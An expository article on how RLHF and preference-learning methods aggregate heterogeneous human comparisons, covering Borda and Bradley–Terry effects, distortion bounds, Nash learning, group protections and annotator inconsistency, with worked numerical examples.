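Borda can also rank another response above one that beats every alternative by a majority and has the highest average value. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses abc and value them at 10, 1 and 0. The other 40% rank them bca and value b at 2, c at 1 and a at 0. Then a beats both alternatives by 60 to 40, and its average value is 6, compared with 1.4 for b. But b has a Borda score of 70% and a only 60%, because everyone prefers b to c. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order can differ from the order by average value even when, in every pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher average value.

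These results assume that each response has its own freely adjustable score. Real reward models calculate scores from shared parameters, which can cause worse failures. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others showing that a model whose score is a weighted sum of features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. As a crude example, suppose a reward model's only feature is length. If people prefer the longer response in most pairs, the model will score the longer one higher even in a pair where everyone prefers the shorter.

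Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win, which is called the Copeland rule. The data no longer show whether a vote was close.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

A response's Borda score depends on the responses it is compared with, so a developer can change the winner even if people's preferences stay the same. If the dataset for the population with the cycle contains ten times as many comparisons of a with b as of the other pairs, the predicted shares become 63%, 51% and 36%, and a ranks first instead of b.

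Adding a paraphrase can have the same effect. If the developer adds a paraphrase of b, people who prefer a to b also prefer a to the paraphrase. The Borda score of a rises to 57%, and b's falls to 53%. This matters for language models because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. The remedy requires a measure of how similar two responses are, so the ranking depends on that measure.

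*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally common types of user, both of whom follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Response | Type A's reward | Type B's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two types' preferences almost cancel out when they compare responses 1 and 2, and 49.8% of users choose response 1. But response 1 wins 57.5% of its comparisons with response 3, while response 2 wins only 52.0%, so response 1 does better the more often response 3 appears.

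Suppose responses 1 and 2 appear equally often, and a response drawn against itself counts as half a win. If response 3 makes up 2% of the pool, response 2 has the higher Borda score, by 50.14% to 50.05%. If it makes up 4%, response 1 leads by 50.20% to 50.18%. If all three are equally common, response 1 leads by 52.4% to 50.7%. Response 2 has the highest average reward in all three cases. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can turn even a slight difference in score into a large difference in how often the language model gives each response.

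The same paper gives an example in which three equally common types of user assign rewards to summaries of different lengths. The first type gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries both have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But two of the three types prefer medium to long, and two prefer medium to short. Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative and have the highest Borda score, though no type strongly favours them. The margin is small because the users who prefer medium do so only slightly and often choose the alternative. If everyone always chose their preferred summary, medium would win by two to one.

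To see whether such reversals occur outside constructed examples, the researchers estimated rewards from Pew Research Center surveys, treating each political group as a type. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase, with four answers ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third answer was the Borda winner, although every group ranked it second or third. The fourth had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

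Changing these proportions could alter the Borda ranking for only 306 (20%) of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, and the top answer for 136. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the comparisons' weight from some answers to others was enough. An important difference from AI feedback is that people in the surveys reported their own views rather than judging answers they might receive.

The comparisons in a dataset also affect how well a reward model works on other data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on responses from one of these, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the test labels 82% of the time, and the one trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data agreed 74% of the time. They attribute part of the gap to the Anthropic data's focus on safety, which means it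 poorly covers many of the differences that matter in the test.

### Why average reward is out of reach

A developer might want to give users the highest reward on average, but pooled comparisons don't reveal the average. The table shows three populations that a developer can't tell apart. A positive number means a person gives the first response a higher reward.

| Population | Share choosing the first response | Average difference in reward |
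|---|---|---|
| Everyone at +0.29 | 57% | +0.29 |
| 60% at +3, 40% at −8 | 57% | −1.4 |
| 20% at +10, 80% at −0.14 | 57% | +1.9 |

Bradley–Terry training gives the first response a reward 0.29 higher than the other response for all three populations. This difference is correct for the first population, has the wrong sign for the second, and is too small for the third.

The averages can differ because the logistic curve flattens out. Increasing the difference in reward from 0 to 3 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 95%, but increasing it from 3 to 8 adds less than five percentage points. People with a very strong preference therefore make almost the same choices as people with a fairly strong one. Halpern and colleagues point out that the average can be recovered only if the chance of choosing a response rises in a straight line with the difference in reward.

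Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people always choose the response they prefer, no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average reward from pooled comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended the result to Bradley–Terry choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* covers every rule in which the probability of choosing a response varies continuously with the difference in reward, as long as there are at least two responses and two types of user.

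One of its proofs keeps the average preference fixed while concentrating it in fewer people. If everyone prefers the first response by 2, it gets 88% of choices. If 10% prefer it by 20 and the rest are indifferent, the average difference is still 2, but the share falls to 55%. If 1% prefer it by 200, the share is 50.5%. Shrinking this minority further brings the share as close to 50% as we like, and the same happens when the minority prefers the second response. So if the number of comparisons a method needs depends only on the average rewards, its data will sometimes be practically coin tosses, and it can do no better than guess. A larger sample could distinguish a share of 50.5% from 50%, but no sample of any size could separate the three populations in the table.

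Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Students who need the grant would gain far more from hearing about it than the others would lose. Training on pooled comparisons can still teach the chatbot to leave the grant out.

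The effect goes beyond a single pair. Suppose people's rewards are weighted sums of features, and the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that Bradley–Terry training then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person counts in proportion to their average P(1 − P), where P is their chance of choosing the first response. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when someone is equally likely to choose either response and about 0.01 when they are 99% likely to choose one of them. People with strong preferences still have influence because their feature weights are larger, but that influence levels off as their preferences get stronger.

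This underweighting isn't always bad. As Siththaranjan and colleagues note, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who uses pooled comparisons adopts this underweighting without deciding whether it suits the case.

### When the order is right anyway

Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average reward if people's departures from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution, and if a mild further condition holds. Independence is plausible for random errors of judgement but less so for lasting differences in taste, because someone who likes one long answer more than average will probably like another more than average too.

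Aouad and colleagues instead assume that preferences are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who departs from the average in one direction, someone else departs equally far in the other. Most choices on each pair then go to the response with the higher average reward. For example, if half the population prefers the first response by 5 and half prefers the second by 3, the first response's average reward is higher by 1, and it gets 52% of choices.

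Standard training can still be biased under this assumption, so they propose the sign estimator, which fits scores so that their order agrees with as many individual choices as possible, ignoring the size of the gaps between them. In a simulation that used AI stand-ins for real people and didn't assume symmetry, the preferences of the model trained this way conflicted with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% under standard training. However, the guaranteed rate of improvement is slow, since halving the error in the estimated feature weights can take about eight times as much data.

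Pooled comparisons can't show whether the assumption holds. The second population in the table isn't symmetric, and the sign estimator would also wrongly rank medium summaries first, because they win a narrow majority against each alternative.

### What annotator records can correct

Links between choices allow a partial correction. Standard training treats the share of people who choose a response as the logistic function of their average difference in reward. When people differ, the true share is approximately

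σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × V

where σ is the logistic function, σ″ its second derivative, d the average difference and V its variance across people. If half the population has a difference of 2 and half has 0, then d and V are both 1. Without the correction, the predicted share is 73.1%. With it, the prediction is 68.6%, close to the true 69.0%. But the approximation fails when people differ a lot. For the population split between +5 and −3, it predicts 0.4% instead of 52%.

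*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that the usual kind of estimator, which fits a model by minimising a loss, can't recover V from anonymous choices. The paper's method trains a model on pairs of comparisons by the same person to predict both answers together. It then estimates V from the model's prediction of how often someone making the same comparison twice would give the same answer. If the data contain no repeats, the model has to infer this from answers to other questions.

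The researchers tested the correction in a simulation with 40 responses arranged in a circle and three types of user, whose favourites were at positions −10, 0 and 10. The average reward was highest near −10 and 10, but DPO favoured responses near 0, roughly as the Borda scores predict. With the correction, the trained model favoured −10 and 10. A stronger correction than the theory recommends worked even better.

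A developer can do better if one person of every type judges each pair and the types are equally common. For example, if two types have reward differences of +5 and −3, their judges both choose the first response 4.7% of the time and both choose the second 0.64% of the time, a ratio of 7.39 to 1. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 2, the sum of the two differences, so the average difference is 1. The calculation works for any number of types that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A developer can therefore run a slightly modified version of DPO on the unanimous comparisons and recover the best policy for average reward.

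This method discards every comparison on which the types disagree, which is 95% of them in the example. The paper proves that with more than three types, any training loss of this general form must also discard them to find the right policy for every population. The ratio between the frequencies of the two unanimous outcomes depends only on the average difference, but the frequency of any pattern of disagreement also depends on how the types differ, so a loss that used it would give different answers for populations with the same average. A developer can use all the data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, but this takes more computing and requires knowing the types.

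The researchers then tested the unanimous method by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3-8B. They relabelled Anthropic's data with the choices of three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and checked how often the results agreed with the true average reward.

| Training data | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One random type per comparison | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous labels from all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

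Both methods gained 4.3 points. But when the three types disagreed about a pair, the researchers discarded their choices and drew new ones until all three agreed. The comparison therefore leaves out much of what a developer would have to pay people for the extra answers.

### Learning a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, tries to detect disagreement without any record of who answered. Its reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that people choose a over b is

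Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response with a large spread wins a share closer to 50% against every opponent, and the method uses such patterns to estimate the spread.

The method summarises a dataset with r², the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. A low value suggests that something missing from the data is affecting people's choices. One test used Anthropic's dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in one part and the more harmless response in the other. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction applied. A second version of the method divides the range of scores into categories.

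| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², categories |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict between the instructions, but they give quite different r² values for the same data. An r² of 0.53 means little unless we know which version produced it, because it could indicate two conflicting instructions under one version and a single instruction under the other.

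The spread of scores was also useful in training. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Using a score near the bottom of each response's range reduced this to 13% with the category version and 20% with the other version. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by about two points. The approach seems well suited to this case because a helpful but harmful response does well under one instruction and badly under the other.

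The method can't overcome the limits of pooled data. If two equally large groups have opposite preferences and every pair splits 50–50, equal means fit the data perfectly with any spread. The same is true if everyone is indifferent between the options.

It also assumes that the scores of two responses vary independently, although the same person judges both. Suppose half of users score two responses at 10 and 9, and the other half score them at 0 and −1. Everyone prefers the first response, but with the correct means and spreads, the formula predicts that only 56% will choose it. To fit the unanimous choices, the method has to estimate much smaller spreads, so it misses a large disagreement about both responses. A wide spread is a good reason to look at a response more closely, but a narrow spread doesn't show that people agree about it.

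### How much welfare can be lost

Even if a developer can't find the response with the highest average utility, training might select one that is nearly as good. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the achievable average utility.

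They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model with sensitivity k, so that someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first with probability σ(k). If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited data. For Borda, and so for RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number.

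| Sensitivity k | Chance of choosing 1 over 0 | Limit for any method | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows with k because more decisive choices give less information about how strong a preference is. For large k, Borda's worst-case loss is at least about k, twice the lower bound for any method, but nobody has shown whether it can reach the upper bound.

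The proof of the limit uses populations that produce the same comparison data. With k = 5, suppose 4.8% of users value a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95.2% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.02. The first group almost always chooses a, and the second often chooses it despite slightly preferring the alternative. Every pair splits 50–50. The average utility of a is 0.048, about 2.5 times that of any other response, but the data don't distinguish a from the others. If there are many responses, a method can identify a only by chance.

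Linking each person's choices could reveal the minority. But in a slight variation of the example, response a loses a majority vote against every alternative. Methods that won't favour such a response, including Borda, can't beat the limit, however many comparisons each person makes.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It skips the scores and looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote. For the population with the cycle, that mix is 50% a, 30% c and 20% b. Since nothing beats the mix in a vote, the response with the highest average utility doesn't either, which limits how much worse the mix can be.

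The difference between the methods grows when the language model has to stay close to its starting point. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most comparisons involve response c, so the other responses' scores depend mainly on how they do against c. Most people like c a lot and like a slightly, while a tiny minority likes only b. The minority's votes help b do slightly better than a against c, so b gets a higher score than a, even though a's average utility is far higher. If the starting model almost never produces c, and the penalty keeps this from changing much, the choice is effectively between a and b, and RLHF picks b.

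If the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of k. This could matter for Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores and compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

These are worst cases, and the exponential case depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does as badly when people compare responses from the starting model.

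All of these guarantees are for the average over the whole population, and a small group can do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to give every group on a list the same guarantee at once, measured against the best single mix of responses for that group. The groups can overlap, and each person still makes only one comparison. The developer must know which groups each user belongs to, both during training and when the model responds.

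The limit for any method stays the same if group membership is unrelated to preferences. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

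## Choosing an objective the data can support

A developer who trains a language model on human comparisons has chosen an objective, even if nobody discussed it. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that loss functions act as implicit rules for combining preferences, often without scrutiny of the values behind them. For Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons, the implicit rule is Borda. A developer who wants a different objective has to check whether the data can support it.

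### What each objective needs

| Objective | What must be identified | Data that suffice | Are pooled pairs enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict choices from a menu | the frequencies on that menu | choices from that menu | only if the menu is a pair |
| Follow Borda, Condorcet, Kemeny or Nash learning | the split on every pair | choices from every pair | yes |
| Follow plurality or instant-runoff voting | choices from the full menu, and for instant-runoff from the surviving options | choices from those menus | not in general |
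| Sample responses in proportion to first choices | the share of people with each favourite | choices from the full menu | only with two responses |
| Maximise average welfare | average differences in utility, in a common unit | many linked choices per person, or three-way choices with known, varied features, plus a convention about units | no |
| Protect the worst-off group | each group's utilities, on a common scale | choices labelled by group, or data that identify the types, plus a convention about the scale | no |
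| Personalise | what each type wants, and the current user's type | linked choices in training, and some information about the user | no |

Even where pairwise comparisons are enough, they settle the matter only for responses that people have compared. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that preference optimisation isn't welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation. This means a developer needs a reason beyond a good fit to the comparisons to treat a reward score as a measure of how much people benefit.

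Sampling in proportion to opinion is the objective closest to achievable. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF and Nash learning both always give the response that a majority prefers, even if the majority is only 50.1%. Random dictatorship samples in proportion to opinion by picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite, so a response that 30% of people like best appears 30% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that no method can do this from pairwise data, because pairwise comparisons don't determine how many people favour each response. Asking each person once to choose their favourite from all the responses would be enough.

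Protecting a group requires more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both give the same average welfare, but an egalitarian rule such as Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, favours the first. One pairwise comparison per person isn't enough to determine which response such a rule should choose, but under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person or one choice among three responses is enough.

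Personalising doesn't strictly require knowing the share of each type, because a developer with enough of one user's choices could ignore the rest of the population. In practice, each user supplies only a few choices and the system fills in the rest from what it has learned about other people, so a mistaken set of types leads to mistaken guesses about individuals. Halpern and colleagues also mention calls to limit personalisation, since it can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think.

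### When equal frequencies are enough

If two mixtures give the same frequencies on every menu, any rule that takes only those frequencies as input must choose the same response for both. A developer committed to such a rule therefore doesn't need to know which mixture is true, and has no reason to ask people questions that would help identify it.

This includes every voting rule in the table and forecasts for menus that people have already faced. If the developer is replacing one menu with another, it also includes the share of people who would be worse off.

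The argument also applies in part to welfare. If a person's welfare is the sum of what they get from each decision, the population's average welfare is the sum of the averages for the separate decisions. Whether the same people gain each time doesn't affect that average. A developer who cares only about average welfare therefore needs to know how strong preferences are, but not how preferences on one question are related to preferences on another.

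Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement by training a small set of coherent reward models whose combined choices match the observed split on each pair. But many different sets could match the same splits, so the reward models need not correspond to groups of real people.

### When the same people keep losing

Choice frequencies are not enough when a developer cares how gains and losses are spread across people. If the canteen in Fishburn's example serves only hot dish a and salad c, the share of diners who get neither their favourite hot dish nor their favourite salad could be anywhere from zero to one half.

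AI systems make many more than two decisions for the same people. If an assistant sides with a 60% majority on each of 20 questions, everybody might be outvoted eight times, or the same 40% of people might be outvoted every time.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's welfare over all the decisions a system makes, compared with choosing between the two options at random. It assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features, and summarises the system's behaviour in an impact vector, which records how far its choices push each feature up or down on average. A person's welfare is the sum of their weights, each multiplied by the matching entry of the vector. Average welfare therefore depends only on the average weights, whereas a limit on how much anyone may be harmed depends on every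 individual's weights.

Suppose an assistant faces two equally common decisions, whether to be formal or casual and whether to write a long or a short answer. In each decision, everyone values their preferred option one unit more than the other. Formal answers and long answers each have 60% support, so the assistant always writes long, formal answers. Compared with choosing by coin toss, each decision is worth +0.5 to people who agree with it and −0.5 to people who don't. The table averages these values over the two decisions.

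| | Concentrated disagreement | Scattered disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Like both formal and long answers | 60% | 20% |
| Like only formal, or only long | 0% | 80% |
| Like neither | 40% | 0% |
| Average welfare | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Welfare of the worst-off | −0.5 | 0 |

If the 80% are evenly divided and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry rule, the two populations produce the same pooled frequencies on every pair of responses, including pairs that differ in both tone and length. In both populations, the choices of people with opposite weights average to an even split, leaving a net 20% who like formal and long answers.

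Now suppose the developer decides that nobody should do worse than they would with a coin toss. The assistant already satisfies this rule if disagreement is scattered. But if disagreement is concentrated, whatever helps one camp hurts the other, so the assistant must give up the whole average gain of 0.1. A developer with only pooled pairs can't tell whether the rule requires giving up all of that gain or none of it.

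Forecasts based on the same choice frequencies can also differ for a new option. Suppose the canteen in Fishburn's example adds a dish that appeals only to diners who prefer both a to b and c to d. Anywhere from none to half of the diners might order it.

Linked choices solve these problems, but they can still miss what people think about fairness. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two equally valuable goods and two recipients. A respondent who wants each recipient to get one good has no reason to favour either recipient when asked about one good at a time, so their answers can't distinguish them from somebody who doesn't care about equality. Asking the respondent to compare two complete allocation policies would reveal the difference.

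Similar trade-offs appear when a developer decides whose preferences to measure. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers how to spend a fixed budget for collecting comparisons. Spending it to maximise average utility can leave one subgroup with almost none, so the paper proposes maximising the average subject to a minimum acceptable utility for each subgroup. Objectives that focus on the worst-off group also depend on identifying that group correctly, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) includes the chance of picking the wrong one in its analysis of such a method.

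### Which ways of combining rewards are well defined

Suppose a developer has identified the types and wants one policy for all of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that only an affine combination of the types' rewards, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, gives a well-defined objective. The proof runs as follows:

1. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes none of its choices.
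2. A rule for combining rewards should therefore rank responses the same way whatever constants we add.
3. The effect of a change in rewards must then be the same wherever the change starts.
4. If the rule is continuous, or never falls when a reward rises, it has to be affine.

The proof also assumes that there are enough different responses for rewards to take every value in some range, and that the rule judges a response only by its own rewards. Step 3 needs a slightly stronger result than step 2 proves. For example, the cube of the average reward isn't affine, but it ranks responses exactly as the average does. For continuous rules, it follows only that the ranking must match that of some weighted sum.

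The paper says this rules out max-min, the proposal to choose the response whose lowest reward across types is highest. An example with two equally common types shows why:

| Response | Type A's reward | Type B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose A's rewards for responses 1 and 2 are 3 and 1, and B's are 0 and 1. Max-min picks response 2, because its lowest reward is 1, while response 1's is 0. But B would make the same choices if its rewards were 5 and 6. The lowest reward would then be 3 for response 1 and 1 for response 2, so max-min would pick response 1. Response 1 has the higher average reward in both cases.

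Chidambaram and colleagues propose a different protection, min-max regret. A type's regret is the reward it loses compared with its best policy, and the developer picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In the example, B loses one unit under response 1 and A loses two under response 2, so the developer chooses response 1. Adding 5 to both of B's rewards leaves the regrets unchanged, because B's best reward also rises by 5.

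The theorem does not apply to min-max regret because the rule also uses the rewards of other responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes in a footnote that Borda escapes the theorem for the same reason, and that this is also the source of Borda's problems. Regret has a similar weakness. Suppose we add a response 3 worth −9 to A and 4 to B. B's regret is now 4 for response 1 and 3 for response 2, so the rule switches from response 1 to response 2, even though it would not choose response 3 itself, which gives A a regret of 12.

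Another way to avoid the theorem's result is to fix a zero point. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure gains and losses against a random choice, so constants cancel, and they derive a max-min rule on that basis. The theorem rules out max-min on raw rewards, but not every way of protecting the worst-off. It does show that such protection needs a reference point, and the developer has to defend the one they choose.

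The theorem also doesn't establish that everyone should count equally, since any set of weights satisfies its conditions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* treats equal weights as the natural choice but accepts that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Pooled comparisons can't reveal the average reward, however, so a well-defined objective may still be impossible to learn from them.

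### Comparing one person's gain with another's

A weighted sum avoids the problem of constants, but it still needs a common unit, and choice data can't show that one person's unit is worth as much as another's.

The Bradley–Terry model puts different people's rewards on a common scale by convention. It measures each person's rewards in units of the randomness in their own choices, so someone who clicks carelessly is treated as having weaker preferences.

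Another common convention puts each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. With all three responses in the example above, the two conventions disagree:

| Response | Average reward | Average on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.50 |

In Bradley–Terry units, A prefers response 1 to response 2 twice as strongly as B prefers response 2 to response 1. But A's rewards span twelve units and B's only four, so B's preference counts for more when each range is rescaled to 0–1.

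This is an old problem in welfare economics. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) traces how the possible rules depend on which comparisons a planner can make between people's utilities. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem showed how little is possible without such comparisons, and Amartya Sen showed that the result changes when some are allowed. John Harsanyi derived weighted sums of utilities from assumptions about rational choice under risk, but the comparisons between people enter through the weights. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) studies a planner who can compare the size of people's gains but not how well off they are. Those comparisons are enough for a weighted sum but not for ordinary max-min, which requires identifying who is worst off.

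If the objective is average welfare, a developer has to adopt some convention. It seems better to state that convention openly and check whether a reasonable alternative would change the chosen response.

### Preparing for the worst mixture

A developer who can't identify the mixture can look for a policy that does reasonably well under every mixture that fits the data. Nash learning does this for average welfare, and Kim and colleagues do it for proportional sampling.

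The method uses an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite response is *a*. Everyone in that group prefers *a* to each alternative, so the group's share can't be larger than *a*'s smallest share in any pairwise comparison. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to its limit.

Take the earlier canteen in which 45% of diners prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 60% prefer b to c:

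| Dish | Largest possible share of first choices | Probability under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 45% | 32% |
| b | 55% | 39% |
| c | 40% | 29% |

The limits add up to 140%, so each dish appears at least 1/1.4, or 71%, as often as exact proportionality would require. No other policy can guarantee more in this case, because each of the three limits is attainable. The guarantee can be much weaker when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using pairs can guarantee more than a fraction 2/M in every population, where M is the number of responses.

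In return, the canteen gives up majority rule, since dish b beats both other dishes head to head but appears only 39% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its proportional share and always choose an option that wins every pairwise vote.

They measured the trade-off using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time but gave at least one group of fans nothing. The cautious policy's recommendations won 60% of the time and gave every group at least 49% of its proportional share. They also describe a setting that lets a developer choose a policy between these two. In another test, they used simulated people to fine-tune a small language model to answer questions about favourite colours. Their method beat the original model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO, but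 the worst-served group still got only 9% of its proportional share.

Caution can sacrifice more when the aim is to protect individuals. In the example of formal and long answers, a developer who wants to avoid harming anyone under either population has to toss a coin for both decisions. If disagreement is scattered, this gives up the average gain of 0.1 to prevent a harm that wasn't going to happen. Sampling in proportion to opinion is a compromise. The assistant would be formal 60% of the time and write long answers 60% of the time, which cuts the worst loss from 0.5 to 0.1 but also cuts the average gain from 0.1 to 0.02.

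A developer can also adjust the degree of caution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces an uncertain reward r with

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the rewards the developer considers possible, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. If r is equally likely to be 2 or −1, this gives 0.39 when β is 10 and −0.36 when β is 1. As β grows, the result approaches the ordinary average of 0.5, and as β shrinks, it approaches the worst case of −1.

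The formula needs a probability for each possible reward. More data will make these probabilities more precise if the uncertainty comes from a small sample. But if several mixtures fit the data equally well, the developer has to supply the probabilities, and more data of the same kind won't correct a bad guess. A few hundred linked answers can sometimes show which mixture describes the actual population, so collecting them seems better than remaining cautious indefinitely.

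### Whether the answers are preferences at all

All these objectives assume that annotators' answers express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold or formed them on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

Their evidence comes partly from PRISM, which contains some repeated ratings. They found 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 57% of the cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected a preference formed on the spot. The cases are a small set chosen for inconsistency, so these percentages don't show how common such answers are.

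The wording of a prompt also affects its ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, when the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 under one wording and 0 under another.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a random utility model doesn't distinguish people who waver between options from people who have no preference, or from people whose answers depend on something the AI system shouldn't learn, such as the order of the options. In all these cases, the analyst can still recover a mixture that fits, and the objective will produce a winner.

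Removing unreliable annotators can change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. Part of the pattern could come from the scale, since somebody who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, the filter would remove some people for having moderate views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether filtering improves the trained model is an open question.

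They don't conclude that developers should abandon human feedback. In many comparisons, one answer is clearly better and people's preferences are probably stable. The doubts are greatest for contested questions about values, where protecting groups and personalising also matter most.

Repeated questions and an abstain button would catch many of these problems, but they can miss differences in how annotators interpret the instructions. Some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. If each annotator answers consistently, the data will look as if they came from stable groups with different preferences. A developer might then train a separate model for each group, when it would be better to rewrite the instructions.
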